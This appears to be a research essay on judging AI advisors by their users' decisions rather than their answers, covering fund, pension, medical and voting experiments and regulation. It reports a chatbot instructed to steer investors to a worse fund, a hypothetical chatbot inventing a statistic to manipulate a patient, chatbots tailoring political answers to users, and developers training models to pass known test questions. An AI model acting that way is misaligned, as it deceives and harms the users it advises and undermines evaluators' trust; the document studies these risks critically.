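Few experiments measure whether AI advice improves people's decisions, because that requires a way to tell a good decision from a bad one. In one that does, by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Others cover investments, pensions, health and personal problems.

The clearest evidence comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. They asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and then 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each payment but only 3% at the end. Since the index multiplies both investments by the same amount, the better fund is the one with the larger value of

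(payment − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee)

For someone who pays in 45 units at a time, this gives 39.1 for fund A and 37.8 for fund B. For someone who pays in 100, it gives 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units and B for larger ones, regardless of how the index performs. Choosing the wrong fund costs the first investor about 3% of what they would have received and the second about 2%.

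Participants fixed their payments before seeing the fees. Of the 300 investors who received no advice, 63.7% then chose the better fund. Another 1,200 consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. Half of these investors knew that the chatbot came from a "bank" whose bonus depended on their choice. A further 600 consulted another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

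| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with an interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid human, not a professional | 80.1% | 48.8% |

If the chatbot's instructions had favored the better fund half the time, an average of 60.8% of investors would have chosen well, slightly fewer than with no advice. By these figures, consulting the chatbot helps investors only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time. For human advisors, the threshold was about 48%, because fewer people followed their bad advice.

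The bad advice came from the model's instructions, not from a lack of financial knowledge. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it answered correctly 99% of the time. A test of that knowledge would have found almost nothing wrong, and would not have detected the instructions that led most investors to the worse fund.

Disclosing the bank's interest didn't help, but investors learned only that the bank would profit from one of the choices, not which one, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for the bias. They could still have treated the chatbot's advice with more caution and compared the fees themselves, but their choices suggest they didn't.

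Real investments seldom have one right answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, then revise their choices after seeing one of two AI recommendations. The recommendations came from two models that are now old, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Given the same information, GPT-4 Turbo had suggested a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a more cautious one. On a scale where the cautious recommendation is 0 and the risky one is 1, the two groups' average portfolios were 0.37 apart after the advice, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices.

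About four fifths of participants changed their choices, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. Including a short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. The risky recommendation increased both expected returns and risk, but the groups showed no detectable difference in Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. How much risk people took with their pensions therefore depended partly on which model advised them. Since everyone received a recommendation, the experiment can't show how either recommendation compares with no advice.

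AI advice about money could still help people who follow it. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane in which following such advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a loss of income. People who follow the advice only partway, as the Korean employees did, might get only part of the gain.

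In medicine, an AI's good answers may not improve people's decisions. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what the patient should do. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all old models now, and the rest used any source they liked. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports that the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. Testing only the models' answers would have greatly overstated how much they helped. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but their diagnostic scores when tested alone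 can't show whether users now do better.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 British adults to talk for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who had talked about hobbies.

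People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, but they may not follow just any advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly. The advice in the British trial was also mostly safe, since fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful and the researchers' filter blocked harmful ones before participants saw them.

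Still, the advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being over a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so people who act on advice may simply be more likely to improve. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off talking to a friend or to nobody. Three weeks may also be too short to judge career advice.

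## How can the quality of users' decisions be measured?

To measure whether an AI system improves decisions, researchers need a trial that compares its users with similar people who don't have it. They also need a way to tell whether a poor result comes from the advice or from how people used it.

### Designing the trial

The first step is to choose a decision and set a penalty for each mistake. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of someone who decides each day whether to salt a car park. Salting it unnecessarily loses 10 points, and leaving it icy loses 100. The forecast puts the chance of frost at 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. Without the forecast, the best strategy is never to salt, because the average chance of frost is only 8%. This loses an average of 8 points a day. Someone who sees the forecast and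 salts only on the two riskier kinds of day loses an average of 5.7 points, so the forecast is worth 2.3 points a day.

A trial that only counted correct decisions would make the forecast look harmful. Someone who never salts is right on 92% of days, while someone who makes the best use of the forecast is right on only 55%, because they often salt for a frost that doesn't come.

Participants also need a reason to pay attention. If the researchers paid $1 per decision and deducted a cent for each point lost, the ideal participant would earn about 94 cents with the forecast and 92 cents without it. Many people might not bother to read the forecast for such a small gain. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) adds that participants must know enough to work out the best decision, including, in this case, how common frost is. Researchers should also pay participants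 by the same rule used to judge their decisions. Otherwise, an apparent mistake may be a sensible response to the payment.

The next step is to choose what to compare the system with. Comparing it with no advice shows whether it is better than nothing, but many people would otherwise search the web, which worked as well as a chatbot in the British trial of political learning. An organization choosing between two AI systems needs to compare them with each other. Participants in every group should be free to look things up. Chen and colleagues showed that advice can make people do less research of their own, and a trial that forbids research would miss that harm.

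The researchers then assign people to groups at random, so that the groups differ on average only in the advice they get. This can go wrong if people in the group without AI use a chatbot anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to monitor what participants use. If colleagues or classmates might share what an AI told them, the researchers should assign everyone in a team or class to the same group.

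Researchers should report results separately for different types of user, since an average can hide harm to some of them. The guidelines recommend defining these groups by, for example, skill or experience with AI before the trial starts, so that researchers can't search the data afterwards for a group with a striking result. But measuring the difference between the effects on two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect with the same precision.

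### Comparing users with an ideal user

To investigate why AI advice helped only a little in a trial, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates how well an ideal user would have done with the same information. Participants in such a trial first decide alone, then decide again after seeing the AI's recommendation.

For example, a participant judges 100 yes-or-no cases. The participant and the AI agree on 60 of them and are right about 50 of those. Of the 40 on which they disagree, 30 are routine, and the AI is right about 24 of those. The other ten are visibly unusual, and the AI is right about only two. The participant doesn't notice this pattern and settles every disagreement by tossing a coin.

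| How the participant decides | Cases right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 64 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree with the AI | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 76 |
| Follows the AI in half of the disagreements, choosing the best half | 76 |
| Ideal user: follows the AI on routine cases only | 82 |

The participant gets 12 fewer cases right than the ideal user, for two reasons. First, the participant trusts the AI too little, following it in only half of the disagreements, while the ideal user follows it in three quarters. Even someone who chose the best half would get 76 right, 6 fewer than the ideal user. Guo and colleagues call this difference the reliance loss. Second, the participant follows the AI in the wrong half, which accounts for the other 6 cases and is called the discrimination loss. The ideal user still gets 18 cases wrong, and avoiding those errors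 would take better advice or more knowledge.

Even the ideal user in this example follows six wrong recommendations on routine cases, because nobody could have known in advance which recommendations were wrong. Yet researchers had often treated following any wrong recommendation as over-reliance.

Developers may need a different fix when people follow an AI too often than when they follow it on the wrong questions. Bansal and others had people answer law school admission questions with help from an AI, and suspected that its explanations made people trust it too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to be more skeptical would therefore have done little good. People needed help recognizing which questions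 the AI was likely to get wrong.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little by combining the two judgments. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing that people and AI together do better than AI alone.

One AI can be more useful than another that is equally accurate if it uses information that its users can't easily use themselves. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 Americans estimated house prices with one of two AI models, whose average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%. The first model used two features of the houses that the researchers had made hard to interpret, while the second used only features that people could understand. Participants'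 errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the first model and 6.0 with the second. When the screen also highlighted where the AI could add the most to people's own judgment, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

Users can fail to benefit from much of the information an AI gives them. Using data from an earlier experiment on spotting deepfake videos, the same researchers estimate that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. The decisions people made with its help contained about 30%, compared with 15% for people working alone. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, a better benchmark score shows only that an AI's answers are worth more to someone who uses them optimally.

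Calculating the ideal user's score is harder when every case is different, as with text documents. With hindsight, a researcher could find a rule that fits every case in the data but would fail on new ones. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar cases and testing the rule on data they held back.

### Scoring advice when the decision is unknown

A weather service doesn't know whether its users are planning a picnic or salting a car park, so several researchers have looked for scores that limit the harm to any user, whatever the decision.

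Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that, for example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. The usual measure of miscalibration is the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that this can be a poor guide to how much miscalibration harms decisions. Suppose a service forecasts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest, when the true chances are 20% and 80%. The average gap is 20 percentage points. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because they would make the same choices with perfect forecasts.

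Other users do lose money. Suppose a roofer can pay $30 to cover an unfinished roof that rain would damage by $100. Covering it is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 30%. On days with a 40% forecast, the actual chance is 20%, so a roofer who trusts the forecast pays $30 to avoid an expected loss of $20, which wastes $10.

Hu and Wu's measure, the calibration decision loss, is the largest average loss that miscalibration could cause any user who trusts the forecasts. They limit payoffs to between 0 and 1, because otherwise the loss could be arbitrarily large. The calibration decision loss is never less than the square of the average gap or more than twice the gap, so in this example, where the average gap is 0.2, it must be between 0.04 and 0.4.

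Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar measure in *U-Calibration*. The U-calibration error is the most that a user who takes the forecasts at face value could lose compared with someone who ignores the forecasts and acts on the long-run frequency of rain. The calibration decision loss also describes the worst case for a face-value user, but it compares that user with a discounting user, who knows what each forecast really means.

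U-calibration error and calibration decision loss can give different results. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a service forecasts a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. Its U-calibration error is zero, because no user would do better by assuming a 50% chance every day. But its calibration decision loss is above zero, because someone who acts only when rain is at least 80% likely would gain from learning that it always rains after a 75% forecast.

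A perfect score on either measure doesn't mean the forecasts are informative. A service that forecast 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated but give its users no new information. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) therefore compares two forecasters directly, by finding the largest advantage one has over the other in any decision. It shows that a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who is almost always right can be at least as good for every user as one who always says 50%.

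Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a forecaster who does well on one score, such as squared error, can still serve some users badly. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that existing methods for protecting every user at once may give some users a weaker guarantee than they could get by learning from past outcomes themselves. Evaluators also need plenty of data, since halving the error in estimating a measure of this kind takes about four times as many forecasts, according to the results in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026).

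These measures work for an AI system that gives probabilities for events with known outcomes, but not for a conversation about whether to change careers. They also assume that every user trusts the forecasts completely, so they don't show how well an advisor would serve users whose trust varies.

### Choosing between two advisors

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI advisors that estimate next month's demand for a product, in thousands of units. Without advice, its managers' best guess has an expected squared error of 1. Advisor A's estimates are 1.2 too high on average, with a noise variance of 0.04. Advisor B's estimates are unbiased but have a noise variance of 0.5.

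A discounting user subtracts A's bias and weighs the result against their prior. Their expected squared error is 1 × 0.04 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.04, with A and 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33, with B. A user who takes the advice at face value has an expected squared error of 1.2² + 0.04 = 1.48 with A and 0.5 with B.

| Managers who take the advice at face value | Average loss with A | Average loss with B | Loss with no advice |
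|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 23% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1 |
| All | 1.48 | 0.50 | 1 |

A is better than B on average only if fewer than about 23% of the managers take A's advice at face value. It is better than no advice on average as long as fewer than about two thirds do. If the company tested only for bias, it would choose B, and if it ran a trial on experts who all correct for the bias, it would choose A. Neither test would show which system is better for this company, because that depends on how many of its managers correct for the bias.

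Some managers may be worse off with A than with no advice, even when A has the lower average loss. If 20% of managers take A's advice at face value, the average loss is 0.33 with A and 0.37 with B, but those 20% would do better with no advice.

The trial needs several decisions from each manager to show how managers use the advice. Suppose their estimates are 0.6 too high on average. Half of the managers might be taking A's advice at face value while the rest correct for all of its bias, which would make the average loss 0.76. Or every manager might be subtracting only half of the bias, which would make the loss 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. With one decision per manager, these two situations would be hard to tell apart because A's noise and each manager's own errors would obscure the difference.

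The company might also ask A's developer to subtract 1.2 from every estimate, which would cut face-value users' loss to 0.04. The company would have to tell managers about the change, because any who kept subtracting 1.2 themselves would end up with estimates too low by almost as much as the face-value users' had been too high.

### Practical difficulties

The demand forecasts have a right answer that the company learns within a month, but many decisions, such as how to vote or whether to end a relationship, have no agreed right answer. Wu and colleagues accept that their method doesn't apply where researchers can't define a correct response. If people agree on the facts but not on how much each mistake matters, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing advisors under a wide range of payoffs. An advisor who does better under all of them is the better choice whichever payoff is right. If the ranking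 changes, researchers can at least report which payoffs favor which advisor.

Some results take years to appear, so researchers have to measure something earlier that predicts them. A trial of pension advice, for example, can't wait for its participants to retire. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the fees alone determined which fund was better, so nobody had to wait to see how the index performed. But early measures can mislead. A chatbot that steered people to cheaper funds might also persuade them to save less. Measuring several outcomes and contacting the same groups again later would reduce this risk, although people drop out and those who weren't given the chatbot may start using it.

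Trials also tend to be small, with participants who differ from real users. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants, mostly people who were easy to recruit. If a trial of that size has two groups of 55, and about half the people in each decide correctly, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 19 percentage points either way. If participants know more about AI than most users, more of them may correct for the advisor's bias, which would make an advisor like A look better than it is.

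One remedy is to recruit people with different levels of experience and report their results separately. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed another, a phased rollout in which some real users get the system earlier than others. If the developer chooses the early group at random, researchers can compare the two groups without relying on volunteers.

By the time a trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model. A change during the trial is worse, because participants in the same group then get different advice. The interviewees recommend testing a frozen version, which keeps the trial consistent but doesn't ensure that the result applies to the next model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating each trial as evidence about one system in one setting. The interviewees also want shared libraries of standard tasks, which would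 make it easier to repeat a trial on a new model.

Tests with simulated users would be faster and cheaper. One language model plays a customer and another tries to help. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on an online shop's customer service, with an old model, GPT-4o, as the assistant. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which model played the customer.

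The researchers then replaced the simulated customers with real people. The assistant succeeded with 31% of real American customers on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Each level of difficulty had only three tasks, so part of the difference between simulated and real customers could be due to chance. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points).

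A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 real people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for how closely its behavior and feedback resembled those of real people, while humans scored 93. The simulators' ratings of conversation quality were also too high. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users are too predictable and cooperative. A simulated user might therefore follow advice that a real one would question or misunderstand. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results from several simulators. Developers could use simulators to find obvious faults, then test the improved system on people.

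Finally, developers may learn to raise a score without helping users. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against relying on measures such as speed, and notes that AI can raise people's scores by making their work more fluent or longer. Users' ratings have a similar weakness, because people may rate an advisor highly for agreeing with them. Payoffs from actual decisions are harder to manipulate, but a developer who knows a trial will ask about two particular funds can train its model to get that question right.

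Evaluators could keep the test cases secret and change them often, although this would limit how much of a shared task library they could publish. They could still publish the type of decision, the payoff and the comparison. Under the guidelines, researchers should also register their plans before collecting data, and an independent party should check that they followed those plans and that the analysis produces the reported results.

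## Should AI advisors be judged by their bias or by their users' decisions?

The company with two demand forecasters could choose between them by comparing its managers' losses. Governments have a harder choice, because millions of people ask the same few AI systems about their health, savings and votes. Some people would judge these systems by how biased their answers are, and others by whether users make better decisions than they would have otherwise.

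Reuter and Schoar argue that regulators of financial advice should ask how clients would have invested without an advisor. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, takes a similar view of voting advice, arguing that chatbots make mistakes but could help people who find party platforms hard to use. Stephanie Brandl, who led the University of Copenhagen tests of chatbots on Danish politics, thinks chatbots are unsuitable for advising voters because they tend to favor certain parties. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving such advice in March 2026.

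### What removing a bias can cost

Advice is meant to help the person who asks for it, and biased advice can sometimes do that. Suppose 1,000 people have worrying symptoms and 50 of them need urgent care. On their own, 35 of the 50 would go to a hospital, along with 100 people who don't need to. A symptom checker biased towards caution sends all 50, plus 150 others. A second checker recommends 50 visits, which matches the number of urgent cases, but 20 of those recommendations go to people who don't need urgent care. In the table, a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed urgent case as 20.

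| | Urgent cases missed | Needless visits | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptom checker | 15 | 100 | 400 |
| Checker that leans towards caution | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Checker with no lean | 20 | 20 | 420 |

Judged by its answers alone, the first checker recommends four times as many visits as necessary, while the second shows no bias. Yet the first prevents most of the harm, and using the second is slightly worse than having no checker. These results depend on how much weight each kind of harm gets. The first, cautious checker is the best of the three only if missing an urgent case is more than 6.5 times as bad as a needless visit. A full count would also include the longer waits that the extra visits cause for other patients.

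The argument applies only to a bias that developers can't remove without making the system less useful. If a checker overstated every risk by 10%, its developer could correct the figures without harming users, and should do so under either standard. If a trial showed that an even-handed version of the system served users just as well, the argument for keeping the bias would fail.

Removing a conflict of interest can also remove the advisor, as with the reforms of financial advice. Reuter and Schoar describe a model by Inderst and Ottaviani in which commissions pay brokers to find clients, so nobody does this if commissions are banned.

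Nobody needs to be paid a commission to reach someone who already has a chatbot on their phone, though somebody still has to pay to run it. Without a chatbot, most people in Britain probably wouldn't use a human advisor. Only 9% of consumers there use traditional financial advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator.

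However, people's willingness to use an advisor doesn't show that they gain from it. Reuter and Schoar point out that the households most likely to benefit from advice are also the least likely to notice misconduct. The case for tolerating a bias therefore needs evidence of what people would have done without the advisor, such as that from the Oregon retirement plan.

### When everyone asks the same advisor

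A human advisor's mistakes affect a limited number of clients, and different advisors may lean in different directions. An AI system can give millions of people advice that leans the same way. Erikson reports that before Britain's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote.

Suppose 5% of the 40,000 voters in a district, or 2,000 people, get advice from chatbots, and the advice changes the votes of one in ten of them. If the chatbots all favor the same party, it gains 200 votes. If those 200 people had listened to friends who were equally likely to push them towards or away from that party, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical net effect would be about 14 votes, the square root of 200.

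Using several chatbots doesn't solve this if they all lean the same way. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots heavily over-recommended two of the 15 parties, and it warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

Scale matters less for purely private decisions. If a chatbot's mistakes cost each saver £10 on average, a million savers lose about £10 million, whether they all make the same mistake or each make a different one. Shared mistakes do extra damage when people's decisions interact, as they do in elections and markets. Mills warns that financial firms that rely on similar models may behave alike and all fail at the same point.

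This objection therefore applies mainly to constant bias in decisions that affect other people. Bias tailored to each user pushes people in different directions, so its effects on an election may partly cancel out even if it misleads individuals. A trial that scored each user separately would miss the collective harm, but researchers could also score the group's decision. The objection would fail for a particular system if its users corrected for the bias, or if they would otherwise all have relied on a more biased newspaper.

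### Users who can't correct for the bias

Many people take advice at face value, and Brandl complains that chatbots make it hard to do anything else. She says in the University of Copenhagen release that users can't see why a chatbot recommends a party or what data the answer relies on, so they can't verify it. Even so, about 26% of people in consumer research for Mills trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few people knew that they would have no formal recourse if the advice was bad.

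These are good reasons to worry about hidden bias, but they aren't reasons to test answers instead of decisions. Only a trial can show how many users take the advice literally. If few do, the more biased system may be the better choice, as with the two demand forecasters. Even users who don't correct for the bias can gain if it is small compared with their own errors. If the users who knew least still decided better with an advisor than without one, the objection would matter little for that use.

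### Decisions without a right answer

Judging AI advisors by their users' decisions seems impossible in an election, because nobody can mark a vote as correct. Testing the advisors for bias runs into the same problem, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about what a neutral answer looks like.

Even a large measured bias can be hard to interpret. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports a finding by the Brazilian research institution FGV that when chatbots mentioned both President Lula and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro, they named Lula first in 98.7% of answers. Caparroz adds that this isn't a sign of political preference. The order could still affect votes, but a survey of answers can't show whether it does. In the shopping experiment, putting sponsored books first in a chatbot's neutral list made little difference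 to what people chose.

Some parts of voting advice do have right answers. In mid-2026, the campaign group Eko asked four chatbots 25 questions about Brazil's election and checked the answers against election law, court decisions, official information and news reports. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or completely wrong, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini.

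A trial could similarly check whether voters who have talked to a chatbot know what the parties propose and choose a party that matches the views they say matter most to them. It couldn't show whether those are the views that ought to matter. For political bias, a trial could therefore score decisions only partially. Fully answering the objection would require people to agree on what makes a vote good.

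### Influence without consent

Suppose a chatbot invents an alarming statistic to get a man to see a doctor, and the doctor finds a treatable cancer. The lie was a success by the decision standard. Many people would say the lie still wronged him, because it manipulated him into a decision that was his to make.

Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted Brazil's ban, wrote that its aim was to prevent algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. That reason doesn't depend on whether the chatbots' recommendations are good.

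All advice influences people, so the objection requires a way to identify the wrong kind. One test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. The man might accept a chatbot that mentioned the dangers before the reassuring facts, but he would ignore the statistic if he knew the chatbot had invented it. By this test, users have little to complain about if a bias is disclosed or they asked for it, as someone might ask for a strict fitness coach. Hidden bias often fails the test, especially if it exploits what the chatbot has learned about a user's fears.

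Evidence that users consented can answer this objection in a way that good results can't. In the shopping experiment, most of the people who had kept a promoted book still wanted it after learning about the promotion. But they hadn't agreed to a hidden sales pitch, and they might have objected more strongly if it had concerned their pensions.

### Early checks and convenient excuses

Bias tests have a practical advantage because a regulator can run them before anyone relies on a system's answers, while harm to users may take years to appear. However, developers can also run small user trials before release.

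Testing a model's answers before a regulator approves it can miss important faults, because the company could later add hidden instructions like those that steered investors to the worse fund. Standard questions can also miss bias that depends on the user. Eko had to pose as a right-wing voter, a progressive voter and a neutral one to discover that some chatbots changed their answers to suit the voter.

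The argument from timing is therefore most convincing when the bias is the same for every user. It would fail if small trials before release predicted later harm better than tests of the AI's answers do.

Critics of the decision standard can also object that developers would use it to excuse bias that makes them money. Suppose a saver has £10,000 in an account that pays 2%. A chatbot recommends its owner's fund, which returns an average of 3% after fees, although a rival fund with the same risk returns 5%. Ignoring the funds' extra risk, the saver who follows the advice earns £100 a year more than in the account but £200 a year less than in the rival fund. A developer who compares the advice with no advice can advertise the £100 gain. Developers can excuse more bias with this comparison when people's alternatives are worse.

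A second comparison, with an unbiased version of the same chatbot, reveals the missing £200. The developer might reply that the fund's fees pay for the chatbot and that the saver would otherwise get no advice. If that is true, the biased advice may be worth allowing, but the developer should have to prove it. Such excuses are mainly a problem with commercial bias, because the developer profits from keeping it.

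### Three kinds of rules

A fiduciary duty regulates an advisor's conduct. It can require the advisor to act only in the client's interest and not to profit from the position, according to the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022). An advisor who secretly takes a commission breaks that rule even if the client makes money, and benefiting clients on average doesn't excuse the breach. But banning conflicts of interest does little to prevent sincere mistakes like those of the Canadian advisors, or to stop a chatbot from favoring a party because of its training data when its developer has no stake in the election.

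Britain's Consumer Duty focuses more on results. It requires financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" and to consider how people really behave. It doesn't guarantee that every customer will do well, though, and the FCA judges firms by what they knew or could reasonably have known at the time.

The duty also limits bias directly. A firm acts in bad faith if it gives customers skewed information or designs an app to manipulate their choices. It may also act in bad faith if its algorithms produce systematically worse results for some groups and it cannot objectively justify the difference.

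Firms have found results hard to monitor. The FCA reviewed responses from 725 of them, and Health & Protection reports that some struggled to track how vulnerable customers fared, underestimated the work involved or looked only at data that was easy to get. In July 2026 the regulator said collecting data and listing metrics isn't enough, according to TLT's *FCA raises the bar on Consumer Duty outcomes monitoring* (2026).

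The duty may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, because the FCA regulates only particular activities. Mills warns that these tools could influence financial decisions without clear oversight, and the review recommends adapting the boundary of what the FCA regulates.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court unanimously passed *Resolução nº 23.755* on March 2, 2026. The resolution forbids AI providers to rank, recommend or prioritize candidates and parties, even if a user asks. It also forbids them to favor anyone indirectly.

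Civil society groups had asked for rules of this kind. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) argue in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* that chatbots answer in private and tailor their answers to the user, so the public can't easily spot errors or unequal treatment. They cite a 2025 survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information.

Lawyers raised practical doubts in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*. Law professor Ana Paula de Barcellos said the court's authority to regulate such matters was contested. Researcher João Victor Archegas said companies would find it difficult to make a different version of a model just for an election, and that Brazil would find it very difficult to make foreign platforms comply.

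Compliance was poor at first. In April, chatbots were still answering questions about who was the best candidate, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). Eko also received some recommendations in June and July. FGV's later survey found that chatbots avoided recommending candidates, but the surveys may have used different questions, so this doesn't prove that the companies had changed their systems.

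The court requires providers to write compliance plans with measurable indicators, and the TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) set out the details in July. Nascimento (2026) argues in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil still needs public tests of whether chatbots obey the ban. Those tests would have to measure bias, because a chatbot can favor a candidate through order or emphasis without recommending anyone. So even with a ban, regulators will still argue about what counts as neutral.

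Erikson objects that the ban removes the benefits of voting advice along with the harm. Traditional matching quizzes mostly attract educated people who are already interested in politics, while a chatbot can answer almost any question at the user's level. Under the ban, people can still ask what a party proposes, so they mainly lose help in turning that information into a choice. The value of that help depends on its accuracy, and the Dutch results suggest it may not be worth much yet.

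### Combining the two standards

Since most of these arguments apply only to certain kinds of bias, a regulator could use both standards. Tests of answers are cheap enough to screen every system, and developers would have to explain any large bias. Systems that people use for high-stakes decisions would also need a user trial, even if they passed the first test. Testers should examine the finished product, including any hidden instructions.

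Regulators could forbid some practices, such as hidden sponsorship and invented evidence, whatever the trial showed. Developers can avoid these practices without making their systems less informative, and users could still object that they never agreed to them, even if the average results were good.

Where a bias remains, companies should disclose its direction and size. Users can't tell from "We may earn commission" how much to discount the advice. A more useful disclosure might be that the chatbot recommended its owner's fund to 70 out of 100 test users who would have done better with another, at an average cost of £40 a year. Erikson suggests that platforms should also show users when and how an advertiser has targeted a political message at them.

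Disclosure can't replace the other rules, because even labels that identified every sponsored book hardly made the chatbot less persuasive. A disclosure rule can also have much the same effect as a ban. After the European Union introduced a disclosure rule for political advertising, major platforms stopped accepting political advertisements there.

Developers should also report results for the group of users that does worst. Suppose that with advisor A, 90 users gain £100 each and 10 users lose £300 each, while with advisor B, the same 90 users gain £50 each and the other 10 gain £20 each. A has the higher average gain, £60 against £47, but B leaves neither group worse off.

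The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* explains that British financial firms have to identify groups that aren't getting good outcomes and find out why. A similar rule for AI advisors should name the groups in advance. Otherwise, developers could divide their users in a way that hides the harm.

Someone also has to check the companies' claims. Erikson proposes independent audits of the advice and of the internal policies that govern it. A politically independent agency could oversee the audits, or universities and civil society groups could conduct them if they had funding and access to data. Few voters would read the results, but news coverage could pressure the companies.

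### Medicine, money and votes

The right combination depends on whether people can agree on what a good decision is and on who suffers from a bad one.

| | Medical advice | Financial advice | Voting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what a good decision is | Often, once doctors know the diagnosis | On fees, but less on how much risk to take | On facts and on matching stated views |
| Who bears the cost of mistakes | Mainly the patient | Mainly the saver, unless many act alike | The whole electorate |
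| Most useful evidence | User trials | User trials and a check for conflicts of interest | Tests of answers across several chatbots |

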